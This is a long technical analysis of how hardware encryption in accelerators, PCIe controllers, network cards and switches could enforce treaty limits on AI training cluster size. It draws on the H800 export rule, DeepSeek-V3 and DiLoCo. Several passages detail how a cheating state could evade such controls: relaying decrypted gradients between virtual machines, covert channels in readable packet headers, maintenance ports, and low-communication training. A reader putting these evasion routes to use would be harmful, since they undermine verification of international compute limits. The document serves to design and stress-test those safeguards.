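*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) lists the host's hypervisor and system administrators among the parties that a confidential virtual machine must keep out. The virtual machine's user has full access to the data and may send it anywhere. A treaty module would instead have to restrict what an owner does with its own data.

Suppose a state has two servers, each with an A100 behind a ccAI controller, and an agreement forbids it from training on both together. Software in the first virtual machine reads the gradients from its A100. The controller encrypts them and the Adaptor decrypts them, as designed. The software then sends them over Ethernet to the second virtual machine, where another Adaptor encrypts them for the other A100. The two chips are now training together, even though both controllers have handled only permitted packets with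 valid tags.

To prevent this, the controllers would have to keep the keys away from the owner's virtual machines. As in the flexHEG protocol for forming clusters, only approved modules would share a key for gradients, and the host would only pass on the ciphertext. The host would still need a readable connection to its accelerator to load programs and data, so the module would have to cap that connection's speed. At Scher and Thiergart's illustrative limit of 125 KB/s, 14 GB of gradients would take about 31 hours to transfer. Saved copies of the weights would take just as long, so they would have to leave the accelerator encrypted so that only approved modules could read them.

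A cap this strict would only work for outgoing traffic. In Asad and Grunseid's simulated model, the host submitted about 181 units of work every 2.6 milliseconds, or nearly 70,000 per second. If each took 200 bytes, the commands alone would need about 14 MB/s, more than a hundred times the cap. Most of this traffic would disappear if the host recorded the sequence once and the GPU replayed it, but the module's designers would have to either require software that does this or allow more incoming data.

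An owner trying to get data out could also hide it in the packets that ccAI forwards unchanged. These packets normally contain nothing secret, so a user loses nothing if the operator reads them. But if the accelerator may read from a 4 GB region of host memory, its choice of which four-byte word to request can signal 30 bits to anyone who reads the packet headers. Ten million such requests per second would carry about 37 MB/s, almost three times what Scher and Thiergart estimate for low-communication training between pods of 128 chips. A treaty module would have to limit or rewrite these requests. IDE has the same weakness, since it leaves headers readable.

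ccAI's compatibility also becomes a disadvantage. If an operator removes the controller, the user sees that the signed report is missing and sends no data. An owner evading a treaty could take the A100 out of the chassis, plug it into an ordinary slot and use it normally. The module can prevent this only if the enclosure disables the accelerator when someone opens it, or if inspectors discover the removal in time. Wang and colleagues also assume that the accelerator's firmware contains no malicious code, which a rival state might not accept.

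Even a perfect PCIe module would not cover the direct links between accelerators. The PCIe version of the A100 has a connector for an NVLink cable to a second card, and data sent over that cable bypasses the controller. On a Rubin GPU, NVLink carries more than 20 times as much data as the PCIe port. Wang and colleagues think their design could work with other connectors if the data travels in units with readable headers and the format is public, but NVLink's format is proprietary.

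On an H100 server, a PCIe module could at least control what each GPU sends to the network card and any traffic between GPUs that uses PCIe instead of NVLink. On Rubin, it would probably miss most of the network traffic too, because that traffic uses NVLink-C2C.

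## Encrypting the cluster network at the network card

Data leaving a GPU over either PCIe or NVLink-C2C has to pass through a network card to reach another rack over the scale-out network. An encrypting card would therefore cover the NVLink-C2C route, which a PCIe module would probably miss on Rubin. Petrie and Aarne point out that Amazon already replaces the network cards in its 72-GPU NVIDIA racks with another manufacturer's.

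### Amazon's card as a precedent

Amazon's Nitro system uses the network card to keep cloud customers' virtual machines apart. According to Petrie and Aarne, security-sensitive operations run on the card instead of the server's main processor. A customer can run any software inside a virtual machine, but that software does not control the card.

A treaty card could work in much the same way. Suppose a GPU in an approved cluster has to send gradients to another rack. The guarantee processor on the card has already checked the approval and loaded a session key into the card's encryption engine. The host processor gives the card the gradients' location in GPU memory and the node that should receive them. The card fetches the gradients by RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets it read and write memory without passing the data through the host processor. It then splits the data into packets,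 encrypts them and sends them. The host never has the key, and if it specifies a receiver that the card has no key for, the card sends nothing.

Much of the necessary hardware exists. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025) describes an NVIDIA card with encryption circuits and 16 small programmable processor cores. A treaty body would still have to control the firmware and stop the card from sending unencrypted packets.

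Nitro is a weaker precedent for physical security. Amazon owns both the server and the card, and its customers can't open either. Under a treaty, the card would have to withstand tampering by the building's owner, and its enclosure would have to include the GPU.

A rack also contains many network cards, and any GPU in the rack can send data over NVLink to the GPU beside an unprotected card. One fast link is enough to carry gradients between clusters, so the treaty body would have to secure every card in the rack.

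### Four protocols and who holds their keys

Network equipment offers several standard ways to encrypt traffic, and they differ in whom the operator has to trust.

MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames between the ports at either end of a cable. According to the equipment maker Extreme Networks, a port blocks all traffic until both ends have authenticated, as a treaty module should. But each switch decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again for the next cable, so all the data is unencrypted inside the switches. A network card's key gives it access to the network, not to particular accelerators, so the switches would have to control which cards can communicate.

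IPsec encrypts the contents of IP packets from one endpoint to the other, so switches can read the addresses but not the data. The two endpoints normally store a separate key for each direction, along with a counter and other information about the connection.

Google developed PSP to avoid storing so much. Each PSP connection has its own key. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, the receiving card calculates that key from a secret device key and information in the packet's header, so it needs the same amount of memory however many connections there are. For sending, the host preferably gives the card the key with each packet. Google Cloud says the company uses PSP within and between its data centers, and IPsec between sites where it has to work with other companies' equipment.

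That last step suits Google, which trusts its own hosts, but it would defeat a limit on cluster size. An owner who read a sending key from host memory could give it to an unapproved card, which could then decrypt the traffic. A version designed for a treaty could let the host store sending keys only in encrypted form, and the card would decrypt them as needed. The card would also have to refuse to issue receiving keys without approval. According to the current Linux documentation, other software exchanges the keys.

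The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, has designed a network protocol for AI and high-performance computing with an optional security layer. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* explains that a management service gives every member of a group the same secret key and updates the group's membership. Each network card can use that key and a sender's address to calculate a separate key for that sender. Switches have no keys, but they can still mark packets to report congestion, or cut the data from a packet they would otherwise drop, because the authentication tag does not cover those changes.

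Like the outside authority in the flexHEG protocol, the management service decides who joins. But an owner who extracted the group key from one card could read and forge the whole group's traffic. Under Petrie and Aarne's protocol, a compromised node in a ring would hold only its own key and one neighbor's.

The table compares what each card would store if 100,000 nodes all communicated directly.

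| Protocol | What it encrypts | Do switches see the data? | Keys for 100,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Ethernet frames on one cable | yes | a few, for the cable to the switch |
| IPsec | IP packets between endpoints | no | about 200,000 |
| PSP | each connection | no | two device keys on the card, 99,999 sending keys in host memory |
| Ultra Ethernet | traffic within a group | no | one group key, or two during a replacement |

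At 32 bytes each, the IPsec keys alone take 6.4 MB. According to slides from the Netdev conference on Linux networking, the card must either have room for the whole table, which costs money, or fetch keys from slower memory. At 800 Gb/s, a new 4 KB packet can arrive every 41 nanoseconds, which leaves little time to fetch a key. *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Xia, Jiang and Yue, 2026) proposes calculating keys for an IPsec-type protocol from a smaller set of stored secrets, much as PSP does.

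A shared group key also makes it easier to remove a node. The manager only has to send one new key to each remaining member, whereas separate sender keys would require about 10 billion encryptions in a group of this size.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that AI data centers need MACsec, IPsec and Ultra Ethernet security together. For limiting cluster size, though, IPsec and Ultra Ethernet security have a clear advantage over MACsec. They encrypt end to end, so a treaty body would not have to trust the switches.

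### Advertised speeds and measured ones

NVIDIA advertises encryption at up to 800 Gb/s with IPsec and PSP on its ConnectX-8 card, and the card's manual also lists MACsec. Burstein lists encryption at line rate and shows charts of all-reduce and all-to-all operations, but the charts do not indicate whether encryption was on. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* advertises an Ultra Ethernet encryption engine for up to 1.6 Tb/s. These are vendors' specifications, and independent comparisons with encryption on and off at 400 or 800 Gb/s are hard to find, especially for the collective operations that training uses.

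Experience with slower cards gives some reason for caution about encrypting at full link speed. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) presents an experimental 100 Gb/s RDMA card built on an FPGA. Sixteen processor cores running encryption software could fill only a small fraction of the link, while encryption circuits on the card could keep up with it. *RoCE BALBOA* also cites evidence that the encryption circuits on NVIDIA's BlueField cards can't keep up with those cards' links.

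In the NVIDIA forum thread *IPSec RDMA using Bluefield-3*, a user reports that turning on hardware IPsec made RDMA very slow and that they could still see unencrypted packets. A second user describes the same problem in *RDMA Encryption on BlueField-3*, after following the suggested instructions. Both may have configured the card wrongly, and the second user captured packets on the card's processor, possibly before they were encrypted. Still, as with NVLink, inspectors would have to test the cable itself.

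Google's Falcon, a hardware transport for data-center traffic, encrypts every connection with PSP or IPsec, according to a Netdev talk. Converge Digest (2025) reports that Falcon carries 200 Gb/s per link with a one-way delay of about 3 microseconds. The figures do not show how much of that delay comes from encryption.

Encryption should add little to the network's delay. A receiving card can't check the tag on a 4 KB packet until the whole packet has arrived, which takes 41 nanoseconds at 800 Gb/s. The AES engine adds another 14 nanoseconds, for a total of 55 nanoseconds each way. Burstein puts a round trip through the network at 5 to 10 microseconds, so encryption in both directions would add about 1% to 2%.

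How much encryption slows training depends on how long the accelerators wait for the network. Llama 3.1 405B has 810 GB of gradients per group of 128 chips, or 6.3 GB per chip, which a 400 Gb/s card can send in 0.13 seconds. If encryption took a tenth of the card's bandwidth, the transfer would take 0.014 seconds longer, or about 0.2% of the model's 6.2-second training step. Training would slow more for models that send activations between racks for every token.

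Asad and Grunseid found a much larger slowdown when traffic was encrypted on NVLink, where chips often have to wait for each other. Confidential computing made training take 24% longer with 8-bit numbers and 13% longer with 16-bit numbers. They attribute the difference to 8-bit steps being shorter, which makes communication a larger share of each step, but their 8-bit steps were slightly longer than the 16-bit ones even without encryption. Encrypting at the network card should slow training less, because engineers already keep the most urgent traffic on NVLink.

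### When the packet counter runs out

Every packet needs a new nonce, which MACsec builds from a packet counter and an identifier for the sender. A note for IEEE 802.1, the standards group responsible for MACsec, gives the ordinary counter as 32 bits, or about 4.29 billion values. The smallest Ethernet frame occupies 84 bytes on the cable, counting the gap before the next one. At 800 Gb/s, the link can therefore carry:

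800 × 10⁹ bits per second ÷ (84 × 8 bits) ≈ 1.19 billion frames per second

The chip-design company Cadence gives almost the same maximum frame rate. At that rate, the counter runs out in 3.6 seconds. Training mostly uses larger frames, which arrive less often, but even with 4 KB frames the counter lasts only about three minutes. When the counter runs out, the card has to switch to a new key or stop sending.

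Longer counters delay this:

| Counter | Smallest frames | 4 KB frames |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, ordinary MACsec | 3.6 seconds | 2.9 minutes |
| 48 bits, Ultra Ethernet | 2.7 days | 133 days |
| 64 bits, MACsec with extended numbering | about 490 years | about 24,000 years |

With extended numbering, MACsec still sends only the lower 32 bits of the packet number in each frame. The receiver keeps track of the upper 32 bits, so the longer number takes no extra bandwidth.

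A long counter prevents repeated nonces, but AES-GCM also becomes less secure as more packets use the same key. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) gives a limit of 2²⁷ to 2³⁴·⁵ packets per key, depending on the security assumptions. One card sending 4 KB packets at full speed would reach the lower limit in 5.5 seconds and the higher one in about 17 minutes. If 100,000 cards encrypted directly with the group key, together they would reach the higher limit in about 10 milliseconds.

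Large groups therefore need separate sender keys. Ultra Ethernet can also use part of the packet counter in calculating each sender's key. When that part changes, the sender and its receivers each calculate the next key without exchanging messages.

Replacing a key that the cards can't calculate takes more coordination. The receivers need the new key before the sender starts using it, and must keep the old one for packets still in transit. A short number in each MACsec or Ultra Ethernet packet identifies its key. PSP cards similarly keep their current and previous device keys. Operators usually replace the device key every day, according to the Linux kernel documentation, and connections have to renew their keys before the second replacement. During a training run that lasts months, a treaty body could use these renewals to check that the cluster still has approval.

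Keysight (2021), a maker of test equipment, found that one early MACsec device lost packets for about 18 seconds during a key replacement. If that happened every three minutes, the link would lose packets a tenth of the time. Another device under heavy load sent traffic to a port in a different security group, a failure that an agreement on cluster size could not tolerate. Newer devices may have neither problem, but a treaty body would have to test for both at 800 Gb/s.

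PSP uses the card's clock for the nonce instead of a packet counter. The Netdev slides warn that adjusting the clock could repeat a nonce. An owner might do this deliberately, so a card used under a treaty would need a clock that nobody could set back.

### Switches that add up gradients

In ring all-reduce, each accelerator sends nearly twice as much data as the gradients it holds, because the partial sums travel around the ring first and the finished sum travels around it afterward. NVIDIA's SHARP technology moves the addition into the network. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) describes how InfiniBand switches intercept the gradient packets, add the numbers at line rate and return the total to the servers. Each accelerator then sends its gradients only once.

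End-to-end encryption prevents this. Suppose two accelerators send the numbers 3 and 5, which are 0011 and 0101 in binary, using the keystreams 1010 and 0110:

0011 ⊕ 1010 = 1001, which is 9

0101 ⊕ 0110 = 0011, which is 3

The switch would add 9 and 3 and get 12, or 1100 in binary. XORing that with both keystreams gives 0, but the correct sum is 8. The authentication tags would not match the new packet either.

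Petrie and Aarne therefore propose making these switches flexHEG nodes, which would decrypt the gradients, add them and encrypt the total. Each switch would need keys, an enclosure and a place in the approved network graph. It would also be an unusually attractive target, because it would hold in plaintext the summed gradients of many accelerators, which an owner would want to pass to a second cluster.

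Switches are more manageable than cards because there are fewer of them, but a large cluster could still have thousands. Burstein describes a two-level network for about 128,000 GPUs, using switches with 512 ports. Such a network needs 512 switches on the lower level and 256 on the upper. If each of a GPU's eight 100 Gb/s links went to a separate network of this kind, the cluster would have 6,144 switches. The treaty body would have to trust all of them under MACsec, but only those that add gradients under SHARP.

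Another kind of encryption lets the switch add encrypted values. Each sender adds a random number to its value, and the receiver subtracts the total of the random numbers from the sum. If two accelerators had the values 3 and 5 and added random numbers of 10 and 6, they would send 13 and 11. The switch would add these to get 24, and the receiver would subtract 16 to get the correct answer, 8. This works exactly for whole numbers of a fixed size but not for the floating-point numbers normally used for gradients, so the accelerators would have to convert the gradients first. The receiver would also need another way to check that the switch had added correctly.

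*NET-SA* (2025) uses such masks in a system where separate clients train a model through a central server. The switch adds the seeds that generate the random numbers and forwards the masked gradients to the server. It therefore doesn't receive the unmasked gradients, but it still has to agree on a key with every client. Unlike SHARP, it doesn't reduce the gradient traffic.

The simplest solution is to give up SHARP and have the accelerators add the gradients. In the Llama example, even doubling the 0.13-second transfer would add only about 2% to a training step. That slowdown may be acceptable to keep keys out of the switches. But all four protocols above protect Ethernet or IP traffic, so a cluster that uses RDMA directly over InfiniBand would need a different protocol.

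### From eight chips to 9,216

A network card can only separate whole scale-up groups, so it becomes less useful as those groups grow. NVIDIA's largest groups have grown from eight GPUs in the standard H100 server to 72 in the Blackwell and Rubin racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips, and Google announced in 2025 that its Ironwood TPU would come in pods of up to 9,216 chips.

The table shows how many groups the cards could distinguish in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and how many whole groups would fit under a limit of 1,000 chips.

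| System | Chips per scale-up group | Groups in the cluster | Groups allowed under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 12,500 | 125 |
| Blackwell or Rubin rack | 72 | 1,389 | 13 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 261 | 2 |
| Full Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 11 | none |

Encryption at the network card could not enforce the limit on full Ironwood pods, because a single pod could exceed it without sending gradients through a network card. Google rates a full pod at 42.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. If training used 40% of that for 90 days, the pod would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the 10²⁶ that Petrie and Aarne use as an example of a per-run limit. An eight-GPU H100 server would perform about 5 × 10²² under the same assumptions.

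Manufacturers have announced even larger groups. In 2025, NVIDIA planned a Rubin Ultra rack with 144 GPU packages for 2027. Huawei announced systems with 8,192 chips for late 2026 and 15,488 for late 2027. An agreement that relied on network cards would have to limit the size of these groups separately or also require encryption on the scale-up links.

Encrypting at the network card is most useful for the eight-GPU servers already in data centers. The cards could enforce a fairly precise limit on cluster size for these servers, many of which contain GPUs that can't encrypt their own NVLink traffic.

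## The H800 export chip and training with little communication

No government has used encryption to limit the size of a training cluster, but the United States has restricted the speed of the links. From October 2022 to November 2023, its export rules for AI chips sold to China included a test of link bandwidth. NVIDIA designed the H800 to pass that test, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train one of the best-known models of the period.

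### The 600 GB/s test

The test appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export control agency. A chip needed a license for China if it met both of these conditions:

- **Links:** at least 600 GB/s in total, counting both directions and every connection except those to volatile memory, such as HBM.
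- **Processing:** a score of at least 4,800, which is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second just reaches it.

The bureau based both figures on the highest values in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, and it generally presumed it would deny a license.

The H100 met both conditions easily. Its NVLink and PCIe connections add up to 900 + 128 = 1,028 GB/s, and its roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second give a score of 16,000. A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so NVIDIA could make the H100 exportable by slowing its links and leaving its processing power for AI almost unchanged.

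The result was the H800. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it. NVIDIA declined to say how it differed from the H100, but an industry source in China told Reuters that its links ran at about half the speed of the H100's. DeepSeek's engineers later reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that NVLink on the H800 runs at 400 GB/s. Adding the PCIe port, which is the same as the H100's, brings the total to 528 GB/s, below the threshold. NVIDIA also reduced the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific computing but hardly at all for training AI models.

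Fortune (2023) explains that the US government chose to restrict link speed because chips with fast links are especially suitable for networking together in data centers. The rule slowed every chip's links a little, but its chip criteria did not limit how many H800s a customer could connect. A Fixed Set instead keeps the links inside a group fast and restricts what crosses the group's boundary.

### Why the bureau dropped the test

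The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in October 2023, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, that new rules would take effect the following month. The bureau removed link bandwidth as a criterion, citing public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains more specifically that the bureau had learned that some chips outside the 2022 controls offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

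Under the new rule, a data-center chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more fell under the strictest controls, whatever the speed of its links. The H800 had the same score as the H100, more than three times that threshold.

The bureau also added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Export Compliance Daily quotes an official who described the test as a guard against stringing chips together to achieve similar performance. For example, three smaller chips that each scored 1,700 would together exceed 4,800, although each is far below it. The new rule applied the same strict controls to any data-center chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so a chip scoring 1,700 would be covered if its area were less than about 287 mm².

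In one reply to a public comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had kept the bandwidth test. The new criteria contain no such test, and the press release also says the test was removed, so the reply was probably a drafting error.

The bureau tried to stop buyers from combining powerful chips by slowing the connections between them, but after a year it went back to restricting the chips themselves. This counts against mild limits on link speed, but the bureau's stated reason concerned chips with only moderately slower links, and a treaty cap would be millions of times stricter.

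### How DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek's engineers trained it on 2,048 H800s in 256 servers, and the main part of the training took less than two months, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each server had eight InfiniBand cards, one for each GPU, and each card carried 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s). NVLink on the H800 carries 200 GB/s each way, of which the engineers achieved about 160.

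DeepSeek's engineers made their first adaptation by not splitting individual layers across GPUs during training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls such splitting inefficient on the H800's slower NVLink. The engineers instead placed different layers on different GPUs and spread the model's experts over many servers.

Experts are alternative blocks of weights within a layer. For each token, the model uses one expert that all tokens share and eight more chosen from 256, so most of its weights are unused for that token. This saves computation, but each token's activations have to travel to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, and the results have to travel back. If the experts are spread over eight servers, the eight chosen for a token might each be on a different one.

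The engineers therefore changed the model so that no token could use experts on more than four servers. A token's activations cross InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then distributes them to the right GPUs inside. The activations are about 7,000 numbers of one byte each. At an effective speed of 40 GB/s, sending them to eight servers takes about 1.4 microseconds, and sending them to four takes half as long. Because NVLink is faster than InfiniBand, a token could use about 13 experts on those four servers without communication taking longer.

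The engineers also sent activations to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that traffic. The results came back at 16 bits to preserve accuracy, so round-trip traffic fell by a quarter. A more compact number format worked in tests, but converting the numbers would have added 50% to 100% to the work of exchanging them, so they dropped it.

Finally, DeepSeek scheduled the work so that the GPUs computed on one batch while exchanging data for another. This avoided most of the waiting, but up to 20 of each H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its computing, had to move data instead. Training on H100s would also have needed some of these units to move data, and DeepSeek did not publish a comparison.

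### What the H800 leaves open

DeepSeek-V3 shows that skilled engineers can train a leading model with less than half of the H100's NVLink bandwidth. How much the restriction set them back is unknown, because nobody trained the same model on H100s. Another team might have been set back more. But after DeepSeek published its methods and released its communication software, later teams could avoid much of the engineering work.

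DeepSeek's use of H800s gives little reason to think that training would be practical under a strict bandwidth cap. The H800 rule did not restrict the scale-out network, which DeepSeek used heavily. A group of 128 H800s with one 400 Gb/s network card each can send 6.4 TB/s in total. Scher and Thiergart's illustrative cap for a group of that size is 125 KB/s, about 50 million times less.

DeepSeek's design would not work under such a cap. Sending one token to experts on four servers produces up to 28 KB of outgoing activations and 56 KB of returning results in a single layer. If that traffic had to cross the capped connection, the connection could carry the outgoing activations of only four or five tokens per second, for just one of the model's 61 layers. A state under a strict cap would need a training method in which the chips on either side of the connection hardly communicate.

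Limiting cluster size could also hinder permitted uses, such as generating text with a trained model. To do this efficiently, DeepSeek's engineers ran V3 on at least 320 GPUs in 40 servers, connected by InfiniBand. A cap around every group of 128 chips would prohibit this arrangement. The model fits on far fewer GPUs, so the owner could still run it, but probably less efficiently.

Slow links also reduce the speed of text generation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates that the model could produce at most about 67 tokens per second for each user over 400 Gb/s InfiniBand, compared with 1,200 on a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs connected by NVLink. These are theoretical limits, which the engineers did not test. To avoid slowing inference, an agreement would do better to allow fast links within fairly large groups of accelerators than to slow every link, as the 2022 rule did.

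### Training apart and averaging every 500 steps

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a low-communication method for training on groups of chips with poor connections between them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin later used this method in their evasion test.

A round of DiLoCo has four parts:

1. Every group starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each group trains its own copy for H steps on its own data, using only its internal links. Group m ends with the weights θₘ.
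3. Each group calculates how far it has moved, θ − θₘ, and the groups average these differences.
4. They apply the average to the original weights, with momentum, and start the next round from the result.

Momentum adds part of the movement from earlier rounds to the update. If a weight starts at 1.00 and one group moves it to 0.90 and another to 0.96, the decreases are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. Simple averaging would set the weight to 0.93. If earlier rounds had also lowered the weight, momentum would lower it further.

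In each round, the groups exchange one number per weight, however many steps they have taken since the last one. With H = 500 steps between rounds, they send 500 times less data than if they exchanged gradients at every step.

Douillard and colleagues trained language models with eight workers on C4, a public collection of web text, and matched the results of ordinary synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. The method also worked when the workers had different kinds of data, and when workers left or joined during the run. The models had at most 400 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

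Later experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) tested DiLoCo on models with up to 10 billion weights. With well-chosen settings, DiLoCo improved relative to data-parallel training as the models grew, and it sometimes gave better results even for small models.

### Training across continents

Prime Intellect, an American company, used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion weights in 2024. Its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* describes training on a trillion tokens with up to 14 servers on three continents. Each server trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then the servers exchanged the changes to their weights as 8-bit numbers. An exchange across all three continents took nearly 8 minutes, so the GPUs were computing about 83% of the time. When all the servers were in the United States, an exchange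 took less than 2 minutes and the GPUs were computing 96% of the time.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a much larger run, in which participants connected over the internet trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They used a related method that also compresses the exchanges. The model performed about as well as models trained conventionally with similar amounts of computation. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because those models also differed in their data and design.

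A common estimate for the computation in a training run is six operations per weight per token:

6 × 72 billion weights × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

DeepSeek-V3 used about seven times as much computation, counting only the 37 billion weights that are active for each token. The example limit of 10²⁶ operations in Petrie and Aarne's scheme is about 200 times as much. Low-communication training has worked for models of a useful size, but these runs are much too small to show that it would work at the scale an agreement might forbid.

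A state that wanted to cheat would also have advantages over these projects. It could use identical chips at every site, professional staff and its own fiber, whereas the internet projects had to deal with participants who came and went. Scher and Thiergart expect violations of an agreement to be covert and perhaps highly distributed. They warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so they think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

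### Two clusters with a 405-billion-weight model

Suppose a state has two approved clusters and wants to secretly train one model on both. Each cluster holds a complete copy of a model with 405 billion weights and takes 10 seconds per step. The clusters exchange uncompressed 16-bit numbers, so each has to send and receive 810 GB. The transfer runs in the background while training continues, so training has to work with updates that are slightly out of date.

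If they exchange gradients at every step, they need:

810 GB ÷ 10 s = 81 GB/s ≈ 650 Gb/s in each direction

If they exchange only once every 500 steps, they need:

810 GB ÷ 5,000 s = 0.162 GB/s ≈ 1.3 Gb/s in each direction

An 800 Gb/s network card could carry the first kind of traffic. The second would use only a small part of the capacity of a single leased fiber. The table shows how often the clusters could exchange updates at different speeds.

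| Link speed, each way | Time for one exchange | Training steps in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 650 Gb/s | 10 seconds | 1 |
| 10 Gb/s | 11 minutes | 65 |
| 1.3 Gb/s | 83 minutes | 500 |
| 100 Mb/s | 18 hours | 6,480 |
| 1 Mb/s | 75 days | 648,000 |

The last row is Scher and Thiergart's cap. At that speed, each exchange would take 75 days, so the clusters could complete only one in a 90-day run. If they compressed the data by a factor of 100, as Scher and Thiergart assume a cheating state might, each exchange would take 18 hours and they could make about 120. It is uncertain whether the clusters would still benefit from each other's work after training separately for more than 6,000 steps, since DiLoCo's main result is for 500.

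If the clusters had to pause training during each exchange, a faster link would keep the lost time small. At 10 Gb/s, they would stop for 11 minutes after every 83 minutes of training, which would make the run about 13% longer.

Adding more clusters doesn't much increase the bandwidth each one needs. If 20 sites averaged their updates in a ring, each would send nearly twice the size of the model per round, or about 2.5 Gb/s on average. With 5,000 chips at each site, the ring would connect 100,000 chips. Model quality is a harder problem for the state, because 20 copies that train separately could drift further apart than two, and the original DiLoCo result used eight.

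### A slow channel or a closed link

Capping bandwidth, unlike withholding keys, always leaves a channel open. If the inspectors in this example cap the connection between the two clusters at 1 Gb/s, ordinary training becomes 650 times slower, but the clusters can still exchange updates every 648 steps. Every improvement in low-communication training makes the channel more useful, so the inspectors would have to keep lowering the cap until it began to interfere with inference.

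If the clusters have encryption modules and the authority refuses to give them keys for each other, neither cluster can read what the other sends over the controlled link. Compressing the data better or exchanging it less often doesn't help. In this respect, the encrypted interconnection that O'Gara and colleagues propose is stronger than any bandwidth cap.

But withholding keys closes only the links that have a module. The clusters need only 1.3 Gb/s, which many other connections could supply. A cluster of 128 GPUs has 16 standard servers, and each server normally has a separate maintenance port. If each of these ports runs at 1 Gb/s, together they can carry 16 Gb/s, twelve times the requirement. The host processor can read the weights from the GPUs and send them through these ports or through a bridge that connects the two clusters.

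Petrie and Aarne's proposal to put the interlock on the network card would close the main route between servers, which ordinary training relies on for bandwidth. The proposal would also need a strict cap on all other traffic leaving the cluster, including the host's readable traffic, to work against low-communication training.

### The costs that remain

Even an imperfect limit restricts which models a state can train secretly. In DiLoCo, each group has to hold a complete copy of the model, plus its gradients and the optimizer's stored values. This typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 405 billion weights needs 6.5 TB before counting activations. That fills more than 80 H100s with 80 GB of memory each. If keys limited groups to 64 H100s, the model would not fit in one group's GPU memory. The state would have to keep part of it in slower host memory or send activations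 between groups, and sending activations requires far more frequent communication than DiLoCo does.

Twenty-three Rubin GPUs can hold the same 6.5 TB, so an agreement would have to define groups by total memory or processing power rather than by number of chips.

A violator would also lose time. If a secret run achieved the 83% compute utilization that Prime Intellect measured across three continents, 90 days of computing would take about 108. An 18-day delay wouldn't stop a determined state, but the state would also need months of preparation and tests on smaller models. It would have to use more sites, and more people would know about the project. Inspectors could look for the regular exchanges of data, although MIRI's test didn't establish whether they would notice them if a patient owner spread the traffic out.

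At very large scales, communication slows training even with the fastest links. As developers add chips to finish a larger run in the same time, each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges and spends a larger share of its time moving data. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that in a three-month run, chips would start to lose significant time to data movement above about 10²⁸ operations, and that a run above about 10³¹ would be infeasible. Much larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, could raise these limits.

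DeepSeek-V3 was about 3,000 times smaller than the lower limit, which may help explain why a moderate cut in NVLink speed did so little harm. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did not study treaty caps, but slower links would make ordinary training inefficient at a smaller scale. A state could respond by using DiLoCo, but it might work less well in a run hundreds of times larger than any published one.

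How much it helps to slow a training run and force it to use more sites depends on the agreement's goal. If the agreement has to prevent even one forbidden model, an 18-day delay helps little. If it has to keep a cheating state from overtaking the others before inspectors find out, a slower run across more sites gives inspectors more time and more places to look. These benefits disappear if the state can restore a fast connection behind the module, because it could then resume ordinary training at full speed.

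## Connecting accelerators around the module

An encryption module controls only the traffic that passes through it. If an accelerator also accepts unencrypted data over its other links, the owner can connect the chips through those links without tampering with the module. The module would still work correctly, and its records would show an approved cluster. A fix has to come from the accelerator, its casing or building inspectors, because faster encryption or longer keys would not affect traffic that bypasses the module.

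### Every exit from a server tray

Petrie and Aarne's description of NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell rack gives an idea of how many connections a design has to cover. Each tray contains four GPUs, two host processors, four network cards and a controller for remote maintenance. It also has eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be empty. With 18 trays, the rack has 72 network cards, 144 drive slots and 18 maintenance controllers, in addition to its NVLink cables. The racks use one network for training, another for storage and the internet, and a third for maintenance.

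A module that guarded only NVLink would miss all of the following routes.

| Route | How it could join two groups | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unused scale-up ports | a direct cable to a chip in another group | ports that stay off without a valid key, or a seal over the connector |
| PCIe through the host | the host processor copies data from a GPU and sends it on | a limit on readable data leaving the GPU |
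| Network cards | ordinary traffic between racks | encryption on every card |
| Storage network | one group saves its weights and another loads them | saved weights that only the first group can decrypt |
| Maintenance network | a permanent connection to every server | a bandwidth cap and separate equipment for each group |

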